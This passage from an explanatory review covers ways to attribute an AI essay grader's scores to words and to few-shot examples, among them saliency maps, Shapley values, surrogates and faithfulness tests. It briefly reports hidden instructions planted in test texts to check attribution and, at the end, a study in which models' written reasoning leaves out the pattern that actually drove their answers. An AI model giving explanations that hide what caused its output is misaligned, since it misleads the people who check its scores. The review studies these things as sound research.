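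The reviews came from SST-2, a public collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers chose two positive and two negative examples with obvious clue words and tested the models on 288 other reviews. They then changed the examples by reversing all the labels, having GPT-4 replace the clue words with neutral ones, or adding a short explanation of each label.

Reversing the labels had the largest effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 96% to 73% with four examples and to 17% with eight, so with eight it was mostly following the reversed labels. InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) lost less accuracy. GPT-2, a much smaller model (124 million parameters), did poorly even with correct labels, and with eight examples it called almost every review negative. These results fit the view that only large models follow reversed labels, but other researchers later disputed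 that view.

Fuxiao Liu and colleagues also made saliency maps for 20 reviews, with four examples in the prompt. They expected reversed labels to become less important to GPT-2 and more important to InstructGPT. They used integrated gradients for GPT-2, but had to use LIME for InstructGPT because its weights were not public.

| Comparison | GPT-2, integrated gradients | InstructGPT, LIME |
|---|---|---|
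| Labels after reversal | Less salient in 20 of 20 maps (p < 0.001) | More salient in 16 of 20 (p = 0.23) |
| Clue words against their neutral replacements | More salient in 20 of 20 (p < 0.001) | Equally or more salient in 9 of 20 (p = 0.17) |

The GPT-2 results are consistent, but GPT-2 could barely do the task. The InstructGPT results are much weaker. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more changes in the same direction would be rare (a sign test gives p = 0.01), but the t-test, which also depends on the size of the changes, showed no significant difference. All 20 maps used the same four examples, so neither test shows whether other examples would have the same effect. The paper's abstract describes the effect on saliency as more noticeable in larger models, although only the change in GPT-2 was significant.

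A more serious problem is that LIME had to estimate up to 20 word attributions from only five altered copies of each text. Many different linear models would fit five scores exactly, so the result depends heavily on the software's settings and on which words it happened to remove. Across five copies, a word can be kept or removed in only 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Two of these, always kept and always removed, give no information about the word's effect, and LIME can't distinguish between words with the same pattern. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues used five copies to save money and list this among the study's limitations. They report that many of the attributions were zero.

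The two models were also studied with different methods, so a difference in their results could come from the model or the method. No saliency maps were made for GPT-3.5-turbo, which responded most strongly to reversed labels.

In 16 of GPT-2's 20 maps, the words of the added explanations were more salient on average than those of the reviews, but the explanations did not make any of the models more accurate. The autism study by Lin and colleagues also showed influence without benefit.

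### Newer methods

Toni Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, generalise the plain gradient so that it can explain more than one token's logit. They define a token's influence as

influenceₜ = ‖vᵀ Jₜ‖

Jₜ is the Jacobian, a table of how each entry of the model's final vector changes with each entry of token t's embedding. The vector v sets the property to explain, which can be the logit of one word, the model's confidence, or the direction in which the whole distribution of next words is most sensitive. Each choice takes only one backward pass.

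None of their experiments involved grading, but their formula could be applied to an expected score S. If wₖ is the output vector of score k, setting v = Σₖ p(k) · (k − S) · wₖ in the formula gives the length of the expected-score gradient from earlier in this section. For a margin between 3 and 2, v is w₃ − w₂. The influence is never negative, so it would show that a word affected the score but not whether the word raised or lowered it. The influences also don't add up to a score shift, whereas integrated gradients can.

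To test their maps, Toni Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell. They compared the best of their methods with the best older one on six open models and two tasks, completing passages and translating German. Theirs was significantly better in 10 of the 12 cases, integrated gradients, an older method, was better in one, and the other was inconclusive. In a separate demonstration with number sequences, a Llama model's predictions depended most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. A map might look roughly like this if a model scored a response by looking up similar scored examples. But some of the earliest tokens were also highly influential, which the researchers attribute to attention sinks, so a map could exaggerate the importance of the first lines of a rubric.

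Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use probabilities instead of gradients. They compare the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

Aᵢ = log [ p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

To calculate the denominator, they try every token in the vocabulary at position i and weight each result by how well that token fits the rest of the prompt. If a score of 3 has a probability of 0.60 with the original word and 0.40 on average with the alternatives, the attribution is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 nats. A negative value means the alternatives would, on average, have made the same response more likely.

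This method could be especially useful for the scores attached to examples. The plausible alternatives after "Score:" are mostly other scores, so the calculation resembles a corrupted-label control for one example at a time. A near-zero attribution could mean that the model did not use the example's score, or that the rest of the prompt made that score so predictable that hiding it removed little information.

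The calculation needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which are easy to obtain when running a model locally but not through most commercial interfaces. It is also slow, because it is repeated for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. To save time, they propose trying only the most probable replacements, which may be necessary for a prompt with several essays.

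### Maps of scored essays

The fullest use of saliency in essay scoring has been on models trained specifically to score. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to three neural scorers, using essays by American high-school students. They used a blank essay as the baseline and checked that the attributions met the completeness property to within 5%.

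The maps showed that the models relied on a narrow range of evidence. For SkipFlow, nothing after roughly the first 30% of a sample essay received any attribution. For another model, based on the language model BERT, most of the attribution went to markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text. The BERT model kept at least 95% of its original QWK when the researchers removed the quarter of the words with the lowest attribution. Shuffling the sentences hardly changed the attributions. Singla and colleagues concluded that the models treated an essay almost as an unordered collection of words.

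The third scorer, a memory network, worked a little like few-shot prompting, in that it stored some graded essays for each score and compared new essays with them. But Singla and colleagues kept the stored essays the same in the input and the baseline, so they could assign attribution only to words in the new essay and did not trace any effect to words in the graded ones.

A more recent study, *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to prompted scoring. It used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, which observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Bueno and colleagues fine-tuned several BERT-style models on the ratings and explained the models' scores with SHAP, which averages how much a feature changes the output when different combinations of the other features are present. In the sun-and-heat case, SHAP would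 give the same 0.35 and 0.45 as the equally weighted LIME fit. They treated each sentence as one feature, which keeps the number of combinations manageable and makes the explanations easier for reviewers to read than shaded words.

They also gave language models a few scored examples and had them score the transcripts, but did not run SHAP on these models. Instead, they used a separate prompt without examples to ask each model for the ten most influential sentences. Removing the sentences SHAP selected generally changed scores more than removing those the language models listed. Without the scored examples in that prompt, the lists could not show how examples had affected the original scores.

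In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 open base models as they scored English writing by Taiwanese college students. For each rubric category, they found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separated good responses from versions deliberately made worse in that category. They then pushed the vectors along these directions and measured the change in score. For a response with damaged grammar, pushing along the grammar direction had almost the same effect as pushing along the vocabulary direction. The advantage of using the direction that matched the damaged category was only about 2% of the effect. They did not make word maps, but their results mean that even if a map highlights every grammatical error in an essay, the model may be responding to a general impression of quality, not applying the rubric's grammar rule.

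### What a reviewer can learn from a map

An attribution map is most useful for finding parts of the prompt that influence the score but shouldn't. If a student's name, a formatting mark or a phrase copied from the question has a large attribution, the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the score. A large attribution on the last example's score would suggest recency bias. The reviewer can then change that part of the prompt and run the model again, which is a more direct test than the map.

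Maps are much less useful for explaining what a response lacks. "The water becomes a gas and floats off" gets a 2 under the puddle rubric because it gives no cause, but a map can't shade words that aren't there. A reviewer could add "in the heat" and see whether the score rises. Organisation is also hard to show, since it depends on the order of the sentences rather than on any one of them.

Which text looks important also depends on the size of the unit highlighted. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token attributions to get sentence attributions, which prevents long sentences from seeming important just because they contain more tokens. But the averages no longer add up to the change in score, so a reviewer measuring how much of that change came from an entire example would need to add the token attributions instead.

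If a model reasons before scoring, the investigator would also have to trace each token of its written reasoning back to the prompt.

Some graders make this kind of tracing less necessary. *Enhancing Multi-Domain Automatic Short Answer Grading through an Explainable Neuro-Symbolic Pipeline* (2024) describes a system that picks out phrases that might earn credit and compares them with each item in the rubric. The simplest version then adds up the points for all items whose similarity to a phrase exceeds a threshold. A reviewer can see which phrase earned each point and object if a phrase resembles the rubric but gets the science wrong.

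## How can a change in score be credited to particular examples?

Someone who writes a scoring prompt keeps, drops or replaces whole examples, not single words. To guide those choices, an investigator can treat each response and its score as one unit and estimate how much of the change in score that example caused. The obvious method is to delete the example and run the prompt again. Because examples affect one another, the measured effect depends on which others are in the prompt, and two reasonable methods can disagree about whether an example raised or lowered the score.

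### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let D be the full list of n examples, and let v(T) be the expected score of the target response when the prompt contains only the examples in T, in their usual order. Leave-one-out measures what example i adds to all the others:

LOOᵢ = v(D) − v(D without i)

The Shapley value measures what the example adds on average, across every combination of the others. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members:

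φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of examples in the set. With these weights, the Shapley value is the average change in score when i is added to the prompt, taken over all n! orders in which the examples could be added one at a time. These orders are used only for counting, since each example still takes its usual place in the prompt.

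Take an invented prompt with three examples, one with a high score (H), one with a medium score (M) and one with a low score (L), always in that order:

| Examples in the prompt | None | H | M | L | H, M | H, L | M, L | H, M, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the target | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

All three examples together lower the score from 2.8 to 2.7, a score shift of −0.1. The next table gives the change as each example joins:

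| Joining order | H | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, M, L | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| H, L, M | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| M, H, L | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| M, L, H | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| L, H, M | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| L, M, H | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.317 | +0.017 | −0.433 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Every joining order starts at 2.8 and ends at 2.7, so the changes in each row add up to −0.1, and so do the Shapley values. The leave-one-out values add up to −0.4.

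The two methods give M credits of opposite sign because they treat interactions differently. On their own, H, M and L change the score by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.4. H and M together give 3.2, but their separate effects would predict 3.3, so their interaction is −0.1. With all three in the prompt, the score is 0.1 lower than the separate effects and that interaction would predict, which is a second interaction of −0.1. Leave-one-out counts both interactions in full against M, because deleting M removes them both, so M's credit is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.1. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the examples involved, so M gets half of the first and a third of the second, and its credit is 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.033 = 0.017.

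Both figures are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting M from this prompt, which would raise the score by 0.1. The Shapley value measures M's share of the whole shift, so reading its +0.017 as a forecast of deletion would wrongly imply that the score would fall.

Interactions also occur in real prompts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five prompt components for AI agents. It reports 183 cases that break the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which a component adds less as others are added.

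### Near-duplicates

Suppose a prompt contains two nearly identical examples, A and B, both short correct answers with the top mark. The expected score is 2.8 with neither and 3.2 with A, B or both. Deleting either one leaves the score at 3.2, so leave-one-out gives each zero credit, the same problem that removing one word at a time had with "Sun" and "heat". A reviewer might conclude that neither example mattered and delete both, and the score would fall by 0.4. The Shapley value credits each with 0.2, because whichever is added first raises the score by 0.4, and each comes first in half the orders.

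Leave-one-out gives too much credit when two examples work only as a pair. If the score stays at 2.8 unless both are present, deleting either one removes the whole 0.4 change, so each is credited with 0.4 and the total is 0.8. The Shapley value again gives each 0.2. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing outputs to parts of long prompts, proves that the Shapley value of an important text is above zero both when one text is enough and when the model needs them all. Two examples with the same score could fit either case. They may repeat each other, but Gao and Gao's results suggest that a model barely looks up labels until one has occurred twice, so the first example might have little effect without the second.

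The Shapley value also has drawbacks. It gives A and B the same credit in both situations, although deleting A has no effect in one and removes the whole effect in the other. A third copy of A would cut each share from 0.2 to 0.13, even though A itself had not changed. If a prompt contains similar examples, it is safer to delete them together as well as one at a time.

### Comparing random sets of examples

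With n examples there are 2ⁿ combinations, which soon becomes too many to run. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, use a random sample of them. They prompt the model with many random sets of examples, all of the same size, and measure its accuracy with each. An example's in-context influence is a difference between two averages:

Iᵢ = (average accuracy of sets with i) − (average accuracy of sets without i)

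The researchers started with 400 labelled examples for each of nine language tasks, such as answering science questions. They filled each prompt with as many examples as would fit, up to 52, and kept the labels balanced. They measured accuracy on 200 other items and ran enough sets of examples for each example to appear at least 30 times on average. They then built new prompts from the most influential examples and tested them on 500 further items.

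These prompts did better than those built by most other methods. Among seven ways of choosing examples, in-context influence had an average rank of 2.96 across all models and tasks, while random choice had 4.37. Examples from the top fifth by influence usually gave only slightly more accuracy than examples from the bottom fifth. Across the 36 published combinations of model and task, the median gap was about 2 points, and in six of them the bottom fifth did better. The gap was 16.3 points with LLaMA-13B on one set of science questions.

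Nguyen and Wong could not say in general what makes an example influential. Some of the worst examples had wrong labels or odd phrasing, but on the task they examined, influence was unrelated to an example's length, its similarity to the test items or how predictable its text was to the model. An example that helps one scorer may also do nothing for another, because the best and worst examples were rarely the same across models, though they matched more often within a model family.

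Because all the sets have the same size, in-context influence compares an example with whatever would otherwise take its place, not with having no example there. In the H, M and L case, the three sets of two have expected scores of 3.2, 2.8 and 2.5. Using these scores in place of accuracy in the formula gives influences of +0.5 for H, +0.05 for M and −0.55 for L. These add up to zero, as influences always do when the investigator runs every set of a given size. If each example in a pool raised the score by 0.2, every influence would be zero. The method can rank examples, but dividing a score shift among them requires sets of different sizes.

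### One score or average accuracy

In-context influence normally measures an example's effect on accuracy over many items, which can hide large effects on individual scores. Suppose a model scores two of four test responses 0.4 too low and the other two 0.4 too high. Adding an example that raises every score by 0.4 corrects the first two and doubles the error in the others, so the average error stays at 0.4 even though all four scores changed.

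Conversely, an example that improves accuracy overall can make a particular student's score wrong. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that the same example can affect different queries differently. They ran each training query with many random sets of examples and recorded how often the model got it right. The model answered some queries correctly with most sets, some with only a few, and some with hardly any. They used these records to train small models that predict whether a given set will work for a given query. Their method's average accuracy was higher than that of the strongest existing selection method, by 2.8 points with Llama 3 8B and 2.4 points with Qwen 2.5 7B.

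Average accuracy suits a test developer who must choose one set of examples for thousands of students. A student who appeals a score needs to know how an example affected the score of that one response. So does anyone studying atypical responses, because a rare kind of response barely affects an average. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can measure either effect, depending on whether v is the expected score of one response or the accuracy over a collection. Papers on choosing examples mostly report effects on accuracy over a collection.

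### Fitting a surrogate model

The linear model that LIME fits to words also works for whole examples. It is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model:

v(T) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ · (1 if i is in T, otherwise 0)

The weight wᵢ is the example's credit. Fitting the linear model to all eight scores in the H, M and L case gives a baseline of 2.85 and weights of +0.325, +0.025 and −0.425. These weights are close to the Shapley values, and no prediction is off by more than 0.075. But they add up to −0.075 instead of the true shift of −0.1, because a linear model cannot represent the interactions between examples. Nguyen and Wong also tried a linear surrogate for choosing examples, and it did almost exactly as well as in-context influence.

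Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the method to language models that answer from documents. An investigator could apply the same steps to scored examples:

1. As in LIME, delete parts of the context at random, here with equal chances of keeping or deleting each, and record the probability p of the original output for a few dozen versions.
2. Convert each probability to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
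3. Fit the surrogate by LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero.

For a yes-or-no rubric, the converted probability is the margin between the two marks. For a graded scale, the investigator could fit the expected score directly.

LASSO lets the method work with fewer runs than there are parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for one text of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients at finding the sentences whose removal mattered most, in tests of question answering and summarising with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They also hid instructions to the model in some of the texts, and the method ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

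*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that so few runs are enough because a model often relies on only a few parts of its context. That is true of a sentence taken from a news article, but it may not be true of a score. If 50 examples each moved the score by 0.02, LASSO might set most of the weights to zero and credit a few examples more or less at random. With eight examples, ordinary regression on a few dozen runs avoids this problem.

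Later work has made such methods faster or more flexible. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by running a smaller model in place of the large one and by testing groups of sources before single ones, but reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful results. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar stored items, because Shapley values are much easier to calculate for it. In both cases, the credit partly reflects the stand-in rather than the model that gave the score.

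Linear surrogates miss interactions such as the one between H and M. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the result for a new set of examples from the results for similar sets. This halved the prediction error in tests of in-context learning. It also improved attribution accuracy by 18% over earlier methods with Qwen3-8B on sentiment labelling and mathematical reasoning. Accuracy was measured by agreement with leave-one-out, so a method that handles duplicates better than leave-one-out would not score higher for doing so.

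Zhang and colleagues also proved that when interactions between examples are small, a linear surrogate gives nearly the same credits as an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. In a simple classification task, the two methods' credits had a correlation of 0.96, and each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with leave-one-out. The choice of method therefore matters little for examples that act mostly independently, and the method that needs the least compute is good enough.

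### Random orders and the problem of position

In *DemoShapley*, Shan Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimate Shapley values by sampling different orders for adding examples to the prompt. They pick some examples at random, shuffle them and measure the model's accuracy with no examples. Then they add the examples one at a time and record the change in accuracy after each. They repeat this with new shuffles until each example's average change settles. A variant gives more weight to changes in short prompts, where each example tends to matter more.

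Shan Xie and colleagues compared the method with several others by choosing examples from one dataset and testing on another. Given 16 film-review sentences chosen by the method, GPT-J labelled the sentiment of financial news with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for examples chosen by in-context influence and 53.2% for random ones. On a harder version of a yes-or-no reading test, the figures were 56.8%, 55.6% and 56.2% respectively, so careful choice made almost no difference. They also found that adding too many examples could reduce accuracy even when all of them had positive values, which can happen because each value is an average over prompts of many lengths.

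In this method, unlike the H, M and L case, the joining order is also the order in the prompt. That changes what the credit means. Imagine a model that looks only at the last example, and gives the target a 3 if that example has a high score and a 2 if it has a low one. Without examples, it gives a 2.5. The prompt under review has H first and L last, so the target gets a 2:

| Method | H | L | Total |
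|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, H always before L | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| DemoShapley, both prompt orders | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

In this prompt, H has no influence on the score because L comes after it. Leave-one-out gives H zero, but it exaggerates the effect of L, since deleting L also moves H into last place. The fixed-order Shapley values add up to the actual shift of −0.5, but they give H some credit because H would raise the score if it were alone. The DemoShapley values describe the two examples fairly across both orders, but they add up to the average shift over those orders, not the shift in this prompt.

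No calculation can remove this ambiguity, because an example's effect depends partly on its position. Nguyen and Wong measured this by running groups of four examples in all 24 orders with OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. The size of an example's influence grew steadily as it moved towards the end of the list, and differed by about 2 percentage points between the first position and the last. Shan Xie and colleagues found that reordering examples hardly affected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on their transfer tasks, but Yoshida found a strong recency bias in GPT-3.5's essay ratings. Order may matter less on familiar labelling tasks than in grading.

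Two methods separate the effect of an example's position from the effect of the example itself. *OrdShap* (2025), which works for any model that reads a sequence, calculates an item's contribution at each position. It then gives one number for the item's content, averaged over positions, and another for how the output changes as the item moves. *Order Matters* (2025) takes a simpler approach, sorting every set of examples by label and then alphabetically, and applying the same reordering to each set. Researchers can then change either the examples or their order while holding the other fixed, and measure how much accuracy varies.

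A tester could also replace an example with a neutral one instead of deleting it, so that the other examples keep their positions. But the replacement would need a score, and that score could affect the result.

The standard Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which examples can be added. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) rules out some orders and can give others more weight. It would suit a pair of examples in which the second is the first answer with one idea added, because the second might be of little use to the model without the first.

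### Reading credit from a single run

The methods above need many runs of the model. *DETAIL* (2024) needs only one, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors. It builds on the account, described earlier, in which a model learns from examples by fitting a small regression inside itself. It works as follows:

1. Run the full prompt once. For each example, save the internal vector at the token just before the label, from a layer near the middle of the model. Save a vector for the target as well.
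2. Fit a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the examples' labels from their vectors.
3. Use an influence function to estimate how the regression's error on the target would change if one example counted slightly more.

The third step requires the correct label for the target, which a grader may not know. The same mathematics gives the effect on the predicted score itself:

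effect of example i = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here mᵢ and m_q are the vectors of the example and the target, yᵢ is the example's score, and ŷᵢ is the score that the regression predicts for it. H is a matrix that depends on all the examples' vectors and the penalty. The first factor is large when the target resembles the example. The second is positive when the example's score is higher than one would expect from the other examples. So an example raises the target's score most if it is similar to the target and has a surprisingly high score.

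In tests of *DETAIL*, researchers gave Vicuna-7B, an open language model, 20 labelled sentences, five of them with wrong labels. They replaced the labels with meaningless letters. They then deleted the ten examples with the lowest credit:

| Accuracy after removing ten examples | Lowest credit removed | Random ten removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 74.7% | 65.4% |
| Film reviews, SST-2 | 60.7% | 46.9% |
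| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| News topics | 41.2% | 37.9% |

Computing the credits took 5 to 10 seconds, compared with 4 to 20 minutes for integrated gradients, LIME and a linear surrogate. These slower methods did little better than random removal, though the surrogate seems to have had only ten random sets of examples to learn from. In a separate test, leave-one-out did little better than chance at finding wrong labels, possibly because one wrong label among 20 examples changes the output too little to detect.

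Credits from one model can help choose examples for another. The researchers used Vicuna's credits to choose which ten examples to delete from prompts for GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's accuracy was on average 17.9 points higher than with random deletions. If the set-up was the same as before, a quarter of the examples in this test probably had wrong labels, and most models would do better without those. That may explain why the credits carried over to GPT-3.5, even though Nguyen and Wong found that models disagree about which examples are best.

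Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, apply a similar method to models that make predictions from tables of data. These models also learn from labelled examples in their input, often thousands of them. Like DETAIL, the method fits a ridge regression to internal vectors from one run, but it treats the regression only as a convenient approximation. On 38 datasets and two models, Benihaddadene and colleagues measured how well it ranked examples in the same order as leave-one-out, and how well it found wrong labels. For wrong labels, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

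| | Agreement with leave-one-out, TabDPT / TabICL | Finding wrong labels, TabDPT / TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| TICDA | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| DemoShapley, eight random orders | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.76 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 / −0.11 | 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Leave-one-out | | 0.90 / 0.80 |

TICDA took less than three seconds per dataset, while leave-one-out and DemoShapley took hundreds of times longer. DETAIL failed on these models, but it was developed for language models, where the best layer and penalty may be different. Leave-one-out was good at finding wrong labels here, though not in the tests with Vicuna.

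TICDA's high agreement is for self-influence, which measures how well an example's own label fits with the rest. Someone explaining a score would want to know an example's effect on other items, and agreement on that measure fell from 0.67 to 0.33 on TabICL. TICDA also assumes that deleting one example leaves the vectors of the others unchanged. With 4,096 examples, those vectors changed by only about 0.5%. But in a scoring prompt with eight essays, each essay is a large part of the input, so deleting one could change the vectors of every later essay substantially.

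An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out, so it has the same weakness with duplicates. If two examples have almost the same vector and the same score, each one's score can be predicted from the other, so the formula gives both little credit.

### How many runs each method needs

The table counts runs of the model for one target response, where each run gives the full set of score probabilities:

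| Method | Formula | 8 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 9 | 51 |
| Exact Shapley value, fixed prompt order | 2ⁿ | 256 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| DemoShapley with 100 random orders | 100n + 1 | 801 | 5,001 |
| In-context influence, half the examples in each set | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ContextCite, smallest setting tested | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| DETAIL or TICDA | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 60 for in-context influence comes from Nguyen and Wong's rule that each example should appear about 30 times. This figure does not grow with the number of examples, but with 50 examples, the other 49 add more random variation to each average. The 100 orders for DemoShapley are an arbitrary choice. In the H, M and L case, 100 random joining orders would give the value of H to within about 0.01.

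Measuring average accuracy multiplies these numbers by the number of test items, so 60 sets and 200 items require 12,000 runs. M.S., Van and Wu (2024, *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*) point out that one related method also tries every order of each set, which with four examples multiplies the number of runs by another 24. Their own method avoids this by using a small model to turn each example into a vector, training a simple classifier on the vectors, and calculating each example's influence on the classifier. This takes only one run of the small model per example, but an example that helps the classifier may not help the language model that gives the scores.

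Trying every order of every set is impractical for most purposes. Eight examples allow 109,601 different prompts, counting every selection in every order. Choosing eight examples from a pool of 50 and ordering them allows about 22 trillion.

The number of runs needed rises again if the investigator can see only a printed score that varies from run to run. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that the Shapley value's guarantees, such as credits that add up to the total, assume that the same input always gives the same output. Leave-one-out for eight examples would take 765 runs at the 85 runs per prompt from the first section's puddle case, and the standard error of 0.1 would still be as large as the effect of M.

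When score probabilities are available and there are eight examples or fewer, the model can be run on every subset of them, which takes at most 256 runs. For a fixed prompt order, these runs give the exact Shapley values, the leave-one-out values and the effect of deleting any pair. With 50 examples, a practical plan is to fit a linear surrogate to the scores from one or two hundred random subsets, then delete the examples with the largest weights, singly and in groups, to check whether the score changes as the surrogate predicts.

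## How far can these explanations be trusted?

An attribution is a claim about cause and effect, so an investigator can test it by changing the prompt and scoring again. In tests on question answering and summarising, some methods predict the effect of deleting text very well. The reasons a model writes for its score are weaker evidence of what caused the score, though experts can check them against the rubric. A measured effect is credible only if it is larger than the variation between identical runs, and it may not hold after the provider updates the model.

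### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the score, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a model gives "The sun warms the water until it evaporates" a 3, and a saliency map highlights "evaporates". A teacher would probably accept this explanation because the rubric requires that word. But if replacing the word with "goes away" left the score at 3, the map would be wrong about this model. A map that highlighted the score of the last in-context example might be faithful, even though the teacher would find it absurd.

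A method that is faithful for one model may fail on another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that averaging a model's attention weights gives good attributions for some models and very inaccurate ones for others. A researcher therefore has to test the method on the model that gives the scores.

### Deleting text and predicting the result

The most common test, the top-k drop, deletes the k parts with the highest attributions and measures how far the log-probability of the original output falls. For a scorer, the expected score is more informative, because an example can push it in either direction. Deleting the examples with the largest positive attributions should lower the score by about the predicted amount, and by more than deleting random examples does. *DETAIL* makes this comparison using accuracy instead of the score. Removing or mislabelling the examples with the highest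 attributions reduced accuracy faster than doing the same to those with the lowest, with randomly chosen examples in between.

For commercial models that don't provide probabilities, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) also generates a new answer after the deletion and measures how much its meaning differs from the original. When the model is a scorer, the investigator can simply compare the scores it prints before and after the deletion.

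A broader test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses many random subsets of the parts. For each subset, the investigator adds up the attributions of its parts to predict that subset's effect, then calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual effects across all subsets. A value of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in the correct order.

This measure can miss errors, as the case of H, M and L from the previous section shows. Across all eight subsets, the LDS is 0.95 for the Shapley values and 0.93 for the leave-one-out values, yet M raises the score according to one method and lowers it according to the other. The leave-one-out values also imply that deleting all three examples would raise the score by 0.4, but it rises by only 0.1. The LDS doesn't reflect the size of such errors because it is a rank correlation, which would stay the same if every attribution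 were ten times too large. A study of score shifts should therefore also report the average error in score points.

### How attribution methods perform

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods on three open models. They calculated the LDS on two collections of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They also used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages, and measured how much the passages improved accuracy. They then gave the model only the three passages that a method ranked highest, or only the other three. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

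| Method | LDS on three datasets | Accuracy gain kept with only the top three passages | Accuracy gain lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.90 | 78% | 19% |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.88 | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 0.67 to 0.73 | 100% | 44% |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.46 | 84% | 24% |

ContextCite had the highest LDS, but TracLLM was best at finding passages that helped the model answer correctly. TracLLM's top three passages alone produced the whole gain, but removing them eliminated less than half of it, probably because the other passages contained some of the same information. A test that only deletes text would understate the value of those three passages. The same could happen with scored examples that resemble one another, so it is worth testing the top-ranked examples on their own as well as deleting them.

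The LDS favours ContextCite because ContextCite's linear model learns from random deletions like those the LDS uses. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at finding the single part whose deletion lowers the probability most, because leave-one-out tries deleting each part. Trinh and colleagues argue that methods score well on these tests by resembling them. Their objection is fair if the aim is to find the passages that support a correct answer, but it matters less if the aim is to learn how deleting an example would change a score.

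Agreement between methods is useful but limited evidence. When two methods disagree about an example, the example may have a near-duplicate or interact with another example, and the investigator can check for both. Methods that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a weakness. All four methods gave low attributions to some passages whose content the model had already learned in training. When Trinh and colleagues used the attributions to guess whether the model had learned a passage's content in training, the results were near chance (52% or less).

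Trinh and colleagues call such low attributions unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer. But a low attribution can be correct when explaining a shift in scores. If the model would have given the same score without an example, the example did not change the score. A low attribution does not show that the model ignores the standard the example illustrates, because the model may have learned that standard in training.

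These results may not apply to grading, because a score may depend slightly on every example, while an answer often depends on a few sentences of a document. With eight examples, an investigator can check this by running the model on all 256 subsets, fitting the attributions on some and testing their predictions on the rest.

### The model's own written reasons

Many graders ask the model to explain its score in words. A written explanation can include what a response lacks, which a saliency map cannot show, and a teacher can read it without training. But the same model writes the explanation, which may leave out what influenced the score.

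A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in few-shot multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question, but their step-by-step reasoning argued for that answer on other grounds and did not mention the pattern. A scoring prompt could have the same problem. If the last example has a score of 3 and recency bias raises the target's score, the model may still justify the score by writing that the response "explains evaporation clearly".

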